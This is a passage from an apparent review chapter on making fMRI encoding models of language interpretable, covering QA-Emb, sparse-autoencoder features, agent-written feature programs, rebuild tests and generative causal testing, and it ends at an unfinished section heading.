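In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) describe QA-Emb, a method that makes each feature the answer to a question, such as "Does the input mention time?" They generated 674 questions by giving GPT-4 six prompts. One prompt asked it to use its knowledge of neuroscience, and another gave it story excerpts to summarise.

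For each word in a story, two smaller language models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-3 8B, answered every question about the preceding ten words. Benara and colleagues coded yes as 1 and no as 0 and averaged the models' answers. They then used the Lanczos filter, delayed copies and ridge regression. Unusually, they compressed the brain responses to 100 components, predicted those, and converted the predictions back to voxels, rather than predicting each voxel directly.

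In the three participants with extended recordings, QA-Emb had a mean correlation of 0.116. This was 26% higher than Eng1000 and 5% higher than BERT, but 7% lower than the best LLaMA model. The LLaMA baseline was strong because Benara and colleagues tried five layers from each of three models for each participant and chose among the 15 by cross-validation. The percentages imply a LLaMA score of about 0.125, so using readable questions lowered the correlation by about 0.009. However, all the models received only ten words at a time, and the gap might be larger if LLaMA had more context.

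The advantage over Eng1000 varied considerably between participants. Another table in the paper, which has slightly different averages of 0.114 and 0.097, lists these scores:

| Participant | Eng1000 | QA-Emb | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| UTS01 | 0.077 | 0.081 | 5% |
| UTS02 | 0.096 | 0.124 | 29% |
| UTS03 | 0.117 | 0.136 | 16% |

The average gain in this table is about 18%, well below the 26% that the paper highlights.

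Few people would read 674 questions, so Benara and colleagues also used elastic net, a regression that sets the weights of redundant features to zero. In participant UTS03, a model with 29 questions reached 0.122, compared with 0.118 for all 985 Eng1000 features. With four delays, the 29-question model has 116 weights per voxel, compared with 3,940 for Eng1000. The margin is small and comes from one person, but anyone can read all 29 questions in a minute or two.

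### When a black box supplies the answers

A person can read the questions in QA-Emb but not the computation that answers them, so researchers have to test whether each feature measures what its question is about. One of the 29 questions is "Is the sentence grammatically complex?" The models that answer it receive ten words, which may start or end in the middle of a sentence. If the models tend to answer yes whenever the words are long or rare, the feature is mislabeled, and researchers who use it to label a brain region will mislabel that region too.

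The voxel correlation is a poor check on whether the features are correct, because a feature could often be wrong without much effect on the score. To save computing time, Benara and colleagues trained one small model, based on RoBERTa, to answer all 674 questions at once. On the test stories, it disagreed with the model it was copying on 11.5% of the answers, yet the mean correlation fell only from 0.114 to 0.111. They explain that each prediction combines many questions and many stretches of text, so single errors matter little. This tolerance for errors lets the method use less computing time.

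Replacing the small model's yes-or-no answers with its probability of answering yes raised the mean correlation to 0.113, and UTS03's from 0.132 to 0.142. A probability can reflect how strongly a passage fits the question, but also things the question does not mention, such as how unusual the wording is.

Benara and colleagues tested the answering models on 54 other classification datasets and found fairly high accuracy. A more direct test would have people answer the experiment's 29 questions about its own stories. A ten-minute story with 300 brain images would require 8,700 answers, with one excerpt per image. The researchers would keep the fitted weights, replace the language models' answers with the human ones, and predict the brain responses again. If the score held up, careful human readers could replace the language models without hurting the predictions. If it fell sharply, the models'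 answers probably contained information beyond what the questions cover.

This test can't be done with a hidden state, because a person doesn't know what number to write down. Using readable questions is therefore an improvement, even when a black box answers them. But it makes only the inputs to the regression readable, and only to the extent that the answers are correct.

### Sparse features from inside a language model

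Lepori and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for readable features inside the language model itself. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable property. The main autoencoder represented the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B using a dictionary of about 32,000 features. It was a Matryoshka autoencoder, trained so that the first 128 features alone could roughly reconstruct the hidden state and later features added finer detail.

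Lepori and colleagues averaged every feature over the tokens of each of the 200 sentences that eight people had heard in the scanner, and added the sentence's average surprisal as another feature. For each voxel, they selected features with LASSO, a regression whose penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, then fitted a ridge regression on the selected features and surprisal. LASSO selected about 18 features per voxel on average.

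These small sets predicted responses nearly as well as the dense hidden states. However, LASSO also reduced the hidden states to a similar number of dimensions, so the small sets were not compared with the full hidden states. Each fit used only 160 sentences, too few for a regression to learn much from thousands of features. Lepori and colleagues found a similar pattern with nine stories of about five minutes each, but their data were group averages for five language regions. The hidden states might have a larger advantage in single voxels with many hours of recordings.

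Lepori and colleagues also ran three older readable feature spaces through the same pipeline: Eng1000, the 29 questions from QA-Emb, and Zeng and Gallant's dictionary of 1,000 word concepts. Their own model outperformed all three. The comparison somewhat favoured it, because LASSO could choose from 32,000 features for each voxel, whereas Benara and colleagues had chosen the 29 questions to predict responses in other people listening to stories.

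Lepori and colleagues labeled features by reading the passages that activate them most. Feature 40 responds to informal talk about emotions and relationships, and feature 79 to descriptions of places. In voxels that respond more to abstract sentences, feature 40 had a positive weight in 144 of 160 cases, and feature 79 had a negative weight in 156. This fits what earlier research on the same recordings found about those voxels.

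Two of the commonly selected features, 44 and 71, are active on a sentence's first token, whatever that token is and whatever the sentence's subject. The regression uses each feature's average activation over the sentence. If the activation is 10 on the first token and zero on the rest, the average is 1 for a sentence of ten tokens and 0.5 for one of twenty, so it measures how few tokens the sentence has. All the sentences had the same number of words, so extra tokens usually came from rare words that the model splits into pieces.

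Feature 44 was one of the two features selected most often in the language regions. Researchers might be right to link it to the effort of processing rare words, but it could also reflect word length. Either interpretation depends on Lepori and colleagues having averaged the activations, because the sum would have been nearly the same for every sentence. A label based on the passages that activate a feature can therefore be wrong for the value used in the regression.

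Adding the sparse features to surprisal did not significantly improve the prediction in voxels that respond more to sentences that are hard to process, or in the middle frontal gyrus, one of the five language regions. Surprisal is a single number with an exact definition, which is about as simple as a model can be. However, Gemma computes the probabilities used to calculate it, so surprisal raises the same problem as the questions in QA-Emb.

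Lepori and colleagues also used the readable features to find a new response pattern among voxels that responded reliably to the sentences but did not fit the two main patterns known from earlier work, which concern difficulty and abstractness. The same ten features predicted responses in a group of 32 such voxels, and most of these features concerned people, relationships and emotions. The researchers then searched 1,490 further voxels for the same profile without using information about voxel location.

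In the five participants with enough matching voxels, 80% of the matches lay in a left-hemisphere region that earlier studies had linked to thinking about other people's minds. Only 23% of the voxels that the ten features predicted well but with different signs lay there. The location provides support for the label that the correlation alone could not. Lepori and colleagues do not claim that the voxels are used for thinking about other minds, because they did not scan these participants during a task that requires it.

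### Features written in code

Mehta and colleagues had a coding agent write a program that turns text into features, so the finished product contains no language model. The agent was not allowed to train a network or download a trained one. Although the agent is a black box, a person can read every line of the program it wrote.

After Mehta and colleagues trimmed the scans to remove the scan-edge confound, the agent's best program looked up each word in a thesaurus-like list of 43 categories of meaning, such as animals or perception. It averages the categories over a ten-word window in four ways, each giving a different weight to earlier words. It also has features for 10 pairs and 23 triples of categories.

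For example, one feature from a slightly earlier version responds to words about thinking or speaking. In "we talked and i thought", the program tags "talked" as speech and "thought" as mental, and gives extra weight to rarer words. Over the window, the speech tag averages 0.10 and the mental tag 0.08. The program adds them, subtracts 0.05, and replaces any negative result with zero, so the feature is 0.13. For "she said it was over", the sum is only 0.049, so the feature is zero. A person can follow these steps with a calculator, which is not possible for a hidden state or an answer in QA-Emb.

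The thesaurus reached a mean correlation of 0.085, compared with 0.083 for GPT-2 XL. It did better in some regions outside the core language areas but worse in the auditory cortex and in speech regions such as Broca's area. This is good evidence that a fully readable model can come close to GPT-2 XL when both receive about ten words, but weak evidence that it is better, because the reported score is the best of 3,949 versions the agent tried on the same three test stories from one participant. GPT-2 XL is also an old model, and it can use much more text than it received here.

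Mehta and colleagues saw the effects of such a long search in another experiment, in which an agent wrote sound features to predict recordings from electrodes in one patient's brain. Improvements after round 170 raised that patient's score by 0.004 but changed five other patients' scores by between −0.002 and 0.001. Hundreds of rounds of feedback had fitted the later features to one patient's brain, even though the agent never trained a network.

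### Rebuilding a model from its description

A program can be readable line by line and still be too long or complicated to understand as a whole. Mehta and colleagues therefore tested whether a short description captures how a model works. Claude Opus 5.5 read a model's code and described the model in at most 200 words. Two new sessions of Claude, without access to the code, then tried to rebuild the model from the description under the original rules. They could run up to six experiments on the stories used in the search, but could not access those used for the final comparison.

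For story listening, Mehta and colleagues used descriptions to rebuild eight models from different stages of the search they had run before trimming the scans. On ten unseen stories, the rebuilt models kept an average of 87% of the original scores. Models from the middle of the search lost the most, up to a quarter of their scores, because they depended on word lists too long to reproduce in a description.

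Quite different features can predict equally well, so Mehta and colleagues also compared the predictions themselves, in the voxels that the original model predicted best. A rebuilt model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.78 with those of its own original, compared with 0.55 for mismatched pairs. They tried all 40,320 possible pairings and found that a difference this large would rarely arise by chance.

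Their work on vision shows why this second comparison matters. One layer of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, predicted brain responses slightly better than the rebuilt models did, at 0.461 against 0.451. But its predictions correlated less strongly with those of the original program, at 0.81 against 0.86 to 0.88 for the rebuilt models. Judged only on predicting brain responses, AlexNet would have seemed at least as good a copy of the program.

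Unlike a voxel correlation, the rebuild test distinguishes a readable program from a huge table of its outputs, because a 200-word text can convey the program but not the table. The test must ban trained networks, because otherwise anyone could rebuild the model perfectly from the instruction "use layer 24 of GPT-2 XL" without understanding it.

The test is limited because the same language model wrote and read the description, and it may fill gaps in the text with the same assumptions both times. The description of the sound features is a dense list of constants and abbreviations that few people could follow, yet new sessions used it to rebuild that model with nearly the same score. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's terms, this is a functionally grounded evaluation, because no people take part. Results from programmers or neuroscientists attempting the same task would be better evidence that people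 understand the model.

A successful rebuild also does not mean that the model describes how the brain handles language, since the new sessions also recreated the features that exploited the scan-edge confound. But the test is cheap for a researcher who already has a readable program. Mehta and colleagues put the cost of rebuilding the story-listening models at about $10, compared with roughly $3,000 for the searches that produced them.

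### Why scores do not carry over between papers

It is tempting to line up the published scores of these models and pick the best. The results for participant UTS03, who appears in several of the papers, show why this fails:

| Features | Fitted on | Tested on | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eng1000 (Benara and colleagues) | about 80 stories | 2 stories | 0.117 |
| GPT-2 XL (Mehta and colleagues) | 8 stories | 3 stories | 0.079 |
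| GPT-2 XL (Mehta and colleagues) | 8 stories | 10 other stories | 0.046 |

The scores in the table can't be used to rank the models, because the experiments differed. Word co-occurrences score far higher than GPT-2 XL, but Benara and colleagues fitted their models on about ten times as many stories and predicted compressed brain responses. GPT-2 XL's score is also 42% lower on the ten other test stories, largely because the participant heard them only once. These differences are much larger than the gains that the papers report for readable features.

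Two papers can use the same recordings for quite different tests. Liu and Kobayashi (2026), in *fMRI Encoding and Decoding with LLMs*, used only one story from the dataset of LeBel and colleagues, "Where There's Smoke", which three participants had heard ten times. They averaged the odd-numbered hearings for training and the even-numbered ones for testing, then swapped the two. The training and test data therefore had independent noise but came from the same text.

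For a model with 768 features at four delays, the regression table has 3,072 columns but only 291 rows, one for each usable image from the story. Without a penalty, the regression could almost always reproduce the training responses exactly, even from random features. Because the test text is the same as the training text, the model would predict those same responses again, and their correlation with the test responses would equal the agreement between the two halves. Liu and Kobayashi reduced this problem with a ridge penalty chosen on separate blocks of the story, but their scores still do not measure how well the features would predict responses to a new story.

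The researchers found that static input embeddings were competitive with hidden states and sometimes better, and they recommend the embeddings as an interpretable baseline. Their set-up put hidden states at a disadvantage because each language model received only the words spoken during a single two-second fMRI image, and they used its last layer, which is often not the best for predicting brain responses. The dimensions of an input embedding also have no labels. To make such a model readable, a researcher could convert it into a dictionary with one coefficient per token and delay, as Aug-GAM does for phrases.

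Anyone proposing a readable model should therefore rerun the baselines on the same participants, stories and pipeline, as Lepori and colleagues did. Reporting the gain over Eng1000 helps, but the gain varies too much between participants to make results from different papers directly comparable.

### Reading the regression weights

When all of a model's features have names, researchers often map their weights onto the brain. Benara and colleagues did this for their 29 questions in two participants. The question about whether a sentence describes a physical setting had large weights in areas known to respond to places. The weights for grammatical complexity resembled a map of the language network. Weights for physical actions were concentrated in the right hemisphere, which had little basis in earlier research.

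Such maps are easy to misread because the features are correlated. Suppose one feature records whether a passage describes a place and another whether it mentions a building, and their correlation in the stories is 0.9. A voxel responds only to places, with no noise. Both features have a variance of 1, and the ridge penalty α equals the number of images. The weights then solve

2w₁ + 0.9w₂ = 1

0.9w₁ + 2w₂ = 0.9

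which gives 0.37 for places and 0.28 for buildings. The voxel ignores buildings, but its weight for them is three quarters as large as its weight for places. On a brain map, it would appear to respond to both.

The sign of a weight can also mislead. If another voxel's response equals the first feature minus half the second, the second feature has a weight of −0.5. But if the two features have a correlation of 0.8, the response still tends to be higher when the second feature is high, because the first usually is too. The negative weight means that the response falls as the second feature rises if the first is held fixed, not that the second feature suppresses the voxel.

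Mehta and colleagues split the credit in another way. The prediction ŷ is a sum of parts ŷ_c, one for each group of features c, so its correlation with the response y is also a sum:

r = Σ cov(ŷ_c, y) / (σ_ŷ σ_y)

Dividing each term by the total gives that group's share of the correlation. In the places and buildings example, the building feature's share is 40%, although removing it would not lower the score. Mehta and colleagues warn that a share describes what the fitted regression uses, "not what it needs".

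They measured the difference in their vision model, which has 14 groups of features. In the primary visual cortex, features that describe the shape of local shading accounted for 38% of the prediction. When the researchers left these features out and refitted the regression, the squared correlation fell by only 1.5%, because other features compensated. In that region, 96% of the squared correlation did not depend on any one group. A group can still matter when removing it causes only a small loss. In the example, the place feature is the only one that matters, but removing it would lower the squared correlation only from 0.96 to 0.81.

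LASSO shortens the list of features, but it doesn't settle which of several correlated features belongs on it. Lepori and colleagues split their 200 sentences into two halves and repeated the selection on each. The most common features across all the voxels they examined were fairly stable, with 11 of the top 15 appearing in both halves. For single voxels, of the features selected in either half, only 24% were selected in both for voxels that prefer abstract sentences, and 19% for voxels that prefer concrete ones. At those rates, if each half selected 18 features, about six or seven would be the same. Claims about what a group of voxels responds to are therefore much safer than claims about a single voxel.

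Similar maps in several people make noise a less likely explanation, but correlated features remain a problem. Participants who listen to the same stories hear places and buildings mentioned together, so the regression can give weight to the wrong feature in all of them. Researchers can report how well each feature predicts alone and how much the score drops without it. This shows how much the features overlap, but to find out which one drives the voxel, researchers need passages that describe places without buildings and buildings without places. Ordinary stories contain few of these, so researchers may have to write or generate them.

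## Testing an explanation by changing the model or the text

To find out whether a voxel responds to places or to buildings, researchers can write a passage about an empty beach, have the participant read it in the scanner, and see whether the response rises. A held-out story is a weaker test, because places and buildings usually occur together there too. If their correlation is again 0.9, a model that uses only buildings will reach a correlation of 0.9 with a noise-free voxel that responds only to places. On the beach passage, that model will predict no response, but the voxel will respond.

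Researchers can test an explanation by editing a language model's features, retraining the model, altering the text it receives, or giving participants new text. Giving participants new text requires another scan, but it is the only method that shows how the brain responds to a change. The others reuse old recordings, so they test explanations of the language model or of the encoding model.

### Removing a property from the features

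Toneva argues that researchers should treat language models as model organisms, like mice or fruit flies, and perturb them to learn why they predict brain activity. In her example, models trained only on text predict responses in the auditory cortex, and the suspected reason is word length. Her group disrupted a model's information about word length, and she reports that its ability to predict the auditory cortex "immediately vanished".

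Toneva does not name the study, but her description resembles an experiment that she published with Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*. They used recordings of six people who had both read and listened to the same 11 stories. For each brain image, they counted the letters in the words presented. They then fitted a ridge regression that predicts the hidden states from this count, and subtracted the predictions. If W is the table of hidden states, L the letter counts and θ the fitted weights, the edited features are

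W − Lθ

Suppose four images contain 20, 30, 40 and 30 letters, and one number in the hidden state takes the values −2, 1, 2 and −1 for those images. A regression without a penalty multiplies each letter count's difference from the average of 30 by 0.2, so it predicts −2, 0, 2 and 0. Subtracting these predictions from the original values leaves 0, 1, 0 and −1, which have no correlation with the letter count. The researchers then refit the encoding model on the edited features and measure how far the score falls. The hidden states may still contain the letter count in a nonlinear form, but the encoding model is linear and can't use it.

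The results are less clear-cut than Toneva's summary. Removing the letter count lowered the scores in the auditory cortex by more than 30%, and removing the word count lowered them by more than 25%. Oota and colleagues conclude that simple properties of the text account for almost all of the text models' success there, but the letter count alone does not. Toneva may be describing a later experiment or simplifying this one. The letter count also reflects the number of words as well as their length, since six five-letter words and ten three-letter words both contain 30 letters. Removing it therefore also removes information about how fast the person spoke.

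Comparing brain regions gives the best evidence that the edit was selective. When people read the stories, removing the letter count from BERT's features lowered scores by 80% to 100% in early visual regions but by at most 20% in language regions. If the edit had damaged the features in general, scores should have fallen sharply in language regions too. Models trained on speech audio also predicted responses in language regions, but they lost that ability once Oota and colleagues removed simple properties of the sound and text. A good score in a language region can therefore have different causes in different models.

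A drop in the score still doesn't prove that the removed property was responsible, because the edit also removes anything correlated with it. When Oota and colleagues removed diphones, which are pairs of adjacent speech sounds, BERT's scores in language regions fell by 20% to 40%, although BERT receives no sound. Their explanation is that many short, common words consist of just a few diphones, so a list of diphones partly identifies the words.

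This method tests an explanation of the encoding model's score. Researchers edit the features after the language model has processed the text, so the language model's predictions don't change. To find out whether the language model uses word length, they would have to put the edited hidden states back into it and check whether its next-word predictions change.

### Training a model to predict the brain badly

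Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, changed the language model to test whether a model needs the information that predicts brain activity in order to handle language well. They used BERT, GPT-2 small and a Llama model with about a billion parameters, and brain recordings of eight people reading the *Harry Potter* chapter and six people reading the stories that Oota and colleagues had used.

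During training, Merlin and Toneva attached two small outputs to the model, one that predicts words and one that predicts voxel responses. Normally, each output's errors would adjust the model's weights to improve that output's predictions. They reversed the sign of the voxel output's adjustment to the model's weights, so the model changed in ways that made voxel responses harder to predict, while the output itself kept learning to predict them as well as it could. They left the word output's adjustment unchanged, which preserved the model's language modelling.

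This kind of training could damage a model regardless of what the brain data contain. Merlin and Toneva therefore trained a control model in the same way but shuffled the order of the brain images, so the voxel output had no real relationship to learn. They compared the two models only for participants where the control had a significantly higher brain score and the models did not differ significantly in language modelling. With BERT and the *Harry Potter* data, six of the eight participants met these conditions.

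They then tested the models on more than 200 datasets covering syntax, meaning, word forms, reasoning and discourse. For each dataset, they trained a small classifier on each language model's features to recognise some property of the text, such as a word's part of speech or whether a sentence contains a negation. They repeated this six times and counted a win for a model only if its classifiers did significantly better.

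The control won significantly more often than the brain-misaligned model, both overall and for BERT and Llama separately. For GPT-2, the difference narrowly missed significance on the *Harry Potter* data (p = 0.055), and the results on the other stories were inconsistent, which Merlin and Toneva attribute to weaker removal of brain-related information. The control did better on average in all five areas of language, but none of these differences was significant across the models and datasets combined.

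Merlin and Toneva's results support the claim that removing whatever predicts brain activity from a language model also removes information about language. This is narrower than their conclusion that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. The loss of language information would be surprising if brain scores came only from confounds. But the control training used shuffled brain images, which have no relationship to the text, so it did not push the model to discard information about the text. Training a model to be bad at predicting any signal that closely follows the text might cause the same losses. Researchers could test this by training against the internal features of an English-to-German translation model, which Antonello and Huth found to be closely tied to brain scores. If the losses were as large, they would not be specific to brain data.

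The results also show how often one model beat the other, but not by how much. A tiny difference counts as a win if it is consistent across the six runs.

Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict brain responses better, an approach called brain-tuning. These models beat the control in every setting and the original pretrained models in most. The comparison with the pretrained models is more important for anyone hoping to improve a model with brain data, because the control's unusual training may have harmed it slightly.

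The experiment tests a claim about what a language model needs, and it has no bearing on interpretability. Merlin and Toneva could run it without knowing what any feature meant. The control model is as hard to interpret as the misaligned one, since both have the same architecture and unlabelled hidden states. Learning that one of them predicts brain responses better would not help anyone understand how either works.

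### Scrambling the text or limiting what the model learns

Researchers can also give the same language model altered text and test how well it predicts brain responses to the original text. If scrambling the words barely lowers the prediction score, the encoding model probably relies little on word order. Researchers have used this approach to separate the contributions of word meaning and syntax.

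Researchers reordered the words of the Pereira sentences in seven ways and deleted different groups of words in five ways, then ran GPT-2 XL on the altered sentences. Word meaning, carried mostly by content words such as nouns and verbs, contributed much more to the brain score than word order or function words such as "the" and "of". Feghhi and colleagues similarly found that static word embeddings account for most of what GPT-2 XL explains in the same dataset.

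The text researchers use to fit the regression affects how they should interpret a drop in the score. If they fit it on intact sentences and test it on scrambled ones, the score may fall only because the hidden states differ from those in the training data. If they also fit it on scrambled sentences, the regression can adapt to them, so a drop is better evidence that information is missing. The conclusion about word meaning held under both procedures.

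However, the changes that lowered the brain score also made GPT-2 XL worse at predicting the next word and moved its hidden states further from the originals. The score could have fallen for any of these reasons. Merlin and Toneva tried to solve this problem in their earlier scrambling experiment by comparing two models whose next-word predictions had worsened by the same amount. Scrambling may also remove less syntax than it seems to, because a reader or a language model can easily guess who ate what from "soup the ate chef the".

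Researchers can also limit what a model can learn during training. For example, a model trained on text reduced to parts of speech could learn a lot about syntax but little about meaning. Researchers have trained versions of GPT-2 and GloVe, which produces static word embeddings, to obtain separate features for syntax and meaning. They found that brain regions differ in their sensitivity to each. These models only receive text like their training data, which avoids one weakness of scrambling. The separation is still imperfect, because words with similar meanings often play similar grammatical roles.

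Both methods test which information in the features produces the encoding model's score. They don't show how the brain would respond to scrambled sentences, because the participants read normal ones. The brain could rely heavily on syntax in ways that the features don't capture or fMRI can't detect.

### Summing up a voxel in a phrase

*Explaining Black Box Text Modules in Natural Language with Language Models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) introduced SASC ("summarize and score"), a method that describes a voxel's encoding model in a short phrase. SASC treats the encoding model as a function that takes text and returns one number, the voxel's predicted response.

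SASC first runs every three-word phrase from a collection of texts through the encoding model and finds the 50 with the highest predicted responses. It gives a random 30 of these to a language model (GPT-3 in this study) and asks for their common theme. For one voxel, the top phrases included "cut the apples" and "sauteed shiitake", and the resulting explanation was "food preparation". SASC generates five candidate explanations in this way.

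To choose between them, GPT-3 writes ten sentences related to each candidate and ten unrelated ones. The score is

average prediction for related sentences − average prediction for unrelated sentences

in units of the standard deviation of the encoding model's predictions. If the related sentences average 0.9, the unrelated ones −0.4 and the standard deviation is 1, the score is 1.3. SASC keeps the candidate with the highest score.

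Singh and colleagues tested SASC on 54 artificial functions with known descriptions, each built to return high values for text about a topic such as sports. SASC recovered the right description 88% of the time, compared with 75% without the scoring step. When they added a lot of noise to the functions' responses, accuracy fell to 68% with scoring and 46% without. These functions suit the method because each was built to have a short description, which a voxel may not have.

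For 1,500 well-predicted voxels in three people, the average score was 1.27 standard deviations. This is probably a little too high, because SASC picks the best of five candidate explanations using the same sentences it uses to calculate the reported score. The explanations also describe only what produces the highest predictions, so an explanation can score well while leaving out the rest of the voxel's behaviour. By contrast, the 200-word descriptions that Mehta and colleagues used had to be complete enough to rebuild a whole model.

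SASC scores an explanation using only the encoding model's predictions, so it tests how well the explanation describes the model. If the model is wrong about the voxel, the explanation will reflect that error.

### Writing stories for a second scan

In *Generative causal testing to bridge data-driven models and scientific theories*, Antonello, Singh and colleagues (2024) also scanned people again. They started with three people who had each listened to about 20 hours of stories, and used SASC to explain 500 well-predicted voxels per person. Each voxel had two encoding models, built on the language models LLaMA and OPT. They picked 17 voxels with varied explanations from the 40 per person for which the two models agreed most closely.

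GPT-4 then wrote 17-paragraph stories, with each paragraph focused on the explanation for one voxel. The participants read these stories in the scanner at roughly the speed of conversation. If an explanation is right, the voxel should respond more strongly to the paragraph written for it than to the others. The encoding models had been fitted to responses to spoken stories, so success with written ones can't come from the sound of the speech.

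Of the 51 voxels, 41 responded more strongly to their own paragraph, compared with about 25 expected by chance. The average increase was 0.2 standard deviations and was significant in each participant. Some of the 41 increases, however, were too small to distinguish from noise in a single voxel.

The participant who read the most stories gives the clearest comparison between what the encoding model predicted and what happened. These are six of that person's 17 voxels, with increases in standard deviations:

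| Explanation | Predicted increase | Measured increase |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | 3.43 | 0.79 |
| Food preparation | 1.61 | 0.60 |
| Locations | 1.90 | 0.46 |
| Time | 2.25 | 0.16 |
| Hair and clothing | 1.30 | −0.10 |
| Surprise | 1.38 | −0.14 |

The predictions are much too large, partly because paragraphs packed with one topic are unlike anything in the original stories. Antonello and colleagues corrected for this and for noise, and estimated that an average increase of 0.53 to 0.83 was achievable in this participant, but the measured average was 0.26. Without the second scan, a researcher would have accepted the explanation for the "surprise" voxel, because its paragraph clearly raised the encoding model's prediction. The scan showed that the voxel itself didn't respond.

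How well a paragraph matched its explanation had almost no relationship with success (an average correlation of −0.05), so badly written paragraphs did not cause the failures. Agreement between the LLaMA and OPT encoding models predicted success much better, and measuring it requires no scanner time. But Antonello and colleagues chose voxels with high agreement, so their success rate would probably be lower for typical voxels.

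The experiment also doesn't test SASC's short explanations alone, because GPT-4 received some of the phrases that had produced the highest predictions and used them in its paragraphs. Antonello and colleagues checked other voxels that had the same explanation but whose top phrases were not in the prompts. Responses in these voxels increased by 0.14, compared with 0.19 in the target voxels. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the topic, although the target voxels may also have had better encoding models.

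A successful explanation may be incomplete. Antonello and colleagues fitted encoding models that each used the answer to a single yes-or-no question. Even with the best question for each voxel, the average correlation was only 0.056, compared with 0.104 for a full model. When they tried to drive the same voxel with two different explanations, usually only one worked. A successful explanation may also be too narrow or too broad. One explanation was "birthdays", but Antonello and colleagues think the voxel more likely responds to something broader, such as social gatherings.

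### Telling similar regions apart

Generated text is most useful for separating properties that occur together in ordinary stories. Three brain regions are known to respond to places, and in one participant a paragraph written for any one of them also drove the other two. Antonello and colleagues then looked for explanations of what drives one region while suppressing the others. For the retrosplenial cortex, they had GPT-4 write stories with place names but no directions, though people usually mention the two together. These stories drove that region selectively.

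For the parahippocampal place area, the explanation that worked was "unappetizing foods", an odd description of a region known for responding to scenes. This shows that the text that best separates two regions may not describe the main function of either. For the occipital place area, the explanation "spatial positioning and directions" still drove all three regions.

Antonello and colleagues used the same approach to look for differences between five regions of the language network in two people. They found no text that drove one region while suppressing the average of the others, and take this as strong support for the view that these regions do the same thing. How well the result supports that view depends on how likely the method was to detect a real difference. The method had already failed to find selective text for the occipital place area, so its failure in the language network is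 only suggestive evidence. The regions could also differ in timing or computation without differing in their average response to any topic.

They also searched the prefrontal cortex for small specialised regions that earlier studies might have missed. Of the candidate regions on which the encoding models agreed, the stories significantly activated 47 of 73 in one participant but only 21 of 128 in another. Some of the regions, such as one that responded to people noticing or recognising each other, were in similar places in both participants. Replication across people is important here because the success rates differed so much.

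These experiments test explanations of the brain. They provide little evidence about how LLaMA or OPT works, because finding that a voxel responds to food preparation doesn't show how either model represents food.

### Driving the brain without an explanation

A black box can also produce text that changes brain responses. Tuckute and colleagues used a language model to choose sentences predicted to raise or lower responses in the language network as a whole. They did not have to describe what the effective sentences had in common. Antonello and colleagues describe this study as the closest earlier work in language fMRI.

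This is a demanding test of an encoding model, because its errors should be easiest to find in sentences with extreme predictions. But passing the test shows only that the model can pick effective sentences. Researchers would still have to work out why those sentences are effective and test that idea separately. In generative causal testing, researchers start with a readable explanation and generate text from it, so the result can count for or against the explanation.

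Antonello and colleagues tried some methods that skip the explanation. In one, they adjusted the hidden states of LLaMA-3 70B as it wrote, pushing them in the direction that should raise the response of a chosen region. With too much adjustment, the model kept repeating the same word fragment. Even well-tuned versions raised the encoding model's predicted response less than stories written from explanations did. In another, they worked backwards from a target pattern of brain activity to a text that should produce it. The resulting stories were hard to follow and did not reliably produce the pattern. The encoding model also predicted responses to them less accurately than responses to the GPT-4 stories. For this kind of test to be fair, the text has to stay fairly natural. Otherwise, an explanation may fail only because the encoding model has never been fitted to anything similar.

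Researchers who already have a readable model can write test passages without first searching for explanations. If the model's features are yes-or-no questions, for example, they could take a question with a large weight in some region and write pairs of passages that differ in the answer but match in length, word frequency and related topics. Human readers would have to confirm the answers. If the region responded more to the "yes" passages, that would be much better evidence for the label than a weight on a brain map. The main drawback is that the test requires another scan, ideally of the same people, which isn't always possible. Antonello and colleagues had to leave one of their three participants out of the prefrontal experiment because that person could not easily return to the lab.

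## Deciding whether the result supports an interpretability claim

Papers on readable encoding models tend to make one or more of four claims: that making a model readable reduces its accuracy only slightly, that an explanation faithfully describes the model, that people can use the explanation, or that the explanation is true of the brain. Any one of these can be true of a model when the others are false, so a reader has to work out which claims a paper makes before judging the evidence.

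### Showing that readability costs little accuracy

This claim rests on a comparison with a black box, and the comparison is fair only if both models have the same text, the same length of context and the same access to anything else that helps, such as recordings from earlier in the scan. The usual precautions also apply to both models, and Binhuraib and colleagues include accounting for head motion among them. When two text-only models predict the same recordings, head motion lowers both models' accuracy, and much of its effect cancels in the comparison. It may not cancel if one model also receives recorded brain responses, because those contain traces of the motion.

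The choice of readable baseline can matter as much as the choice of black box. Mehta and colleagues developed their vision model using recordings from five people, then tested the finished program's features on another dataset, with four participants. In the ventral visual cortex, which includes areas that respond to objects and scenes, the features scored 0.317. The best of seven older readable models scored 0.256, so the gain was 24%. But a regression combining all seven older models scored 0.283, which reduced the gain to 12%. The combined baseline better shows what the new features add, because anyone could already have used the seven models together.

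A claim that a readable model loses little predictive performance also needs a limit on how much loss counts as little. Suppose a black box has an average score of 0.125 over eight participants and a readable model scores 0.009 lower, with a standard error of 0.006 for the difference. The difference is not significant, but this doesn't show that the models perform equally well, because the 95% confidence interval runs from a gain of 0.005 to a loss of 0.023, or 18% of the black box's score. To support the claim, researchers should state the largest acceptable loss in advance and show that the whole interval stays within it.

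### Testing an explanation against the model

A person can test whether an explanation is faithful by using it to predict what the model will do. They read the explanation and two new passages, then say which passage the model will predict a higher response to. Rebuilding the whole model from a description, as Mehta and colleagues did for story listening, is a stricter version of this test.

A rebuilt model may resemble the original simply because both do the same job. Mehta and colleagues controlled for this in a separate set of experiments, in which the agent wrote small transformers by hand. One classified the sentiment of a text by matching 1,515 hand-written word patterns, reversing positive evidence that came after a negating word, and adding up the rest. New sessions of Claude rebuilt this model and three others for language tasks from descriptions of at most 200 words. The rebuilt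 models were about 1.4 percentage points less accurate on average. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.74 with the originals', compared with 0.51 for models that other sessions built for the same tasks without a description.

So the task alone accounts for much of the agreement, and only the difference between 0.74 and 0.51 is evidence for the descriptions. A 200-word text has no room for 1,515 word patterns. Such a description can be faithful about the steps of the computation but leave the reader to guess most of the content. That would be a serious omission for a voxel model, since the content is usually what researchers care about.

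### Finding out whether people can use it

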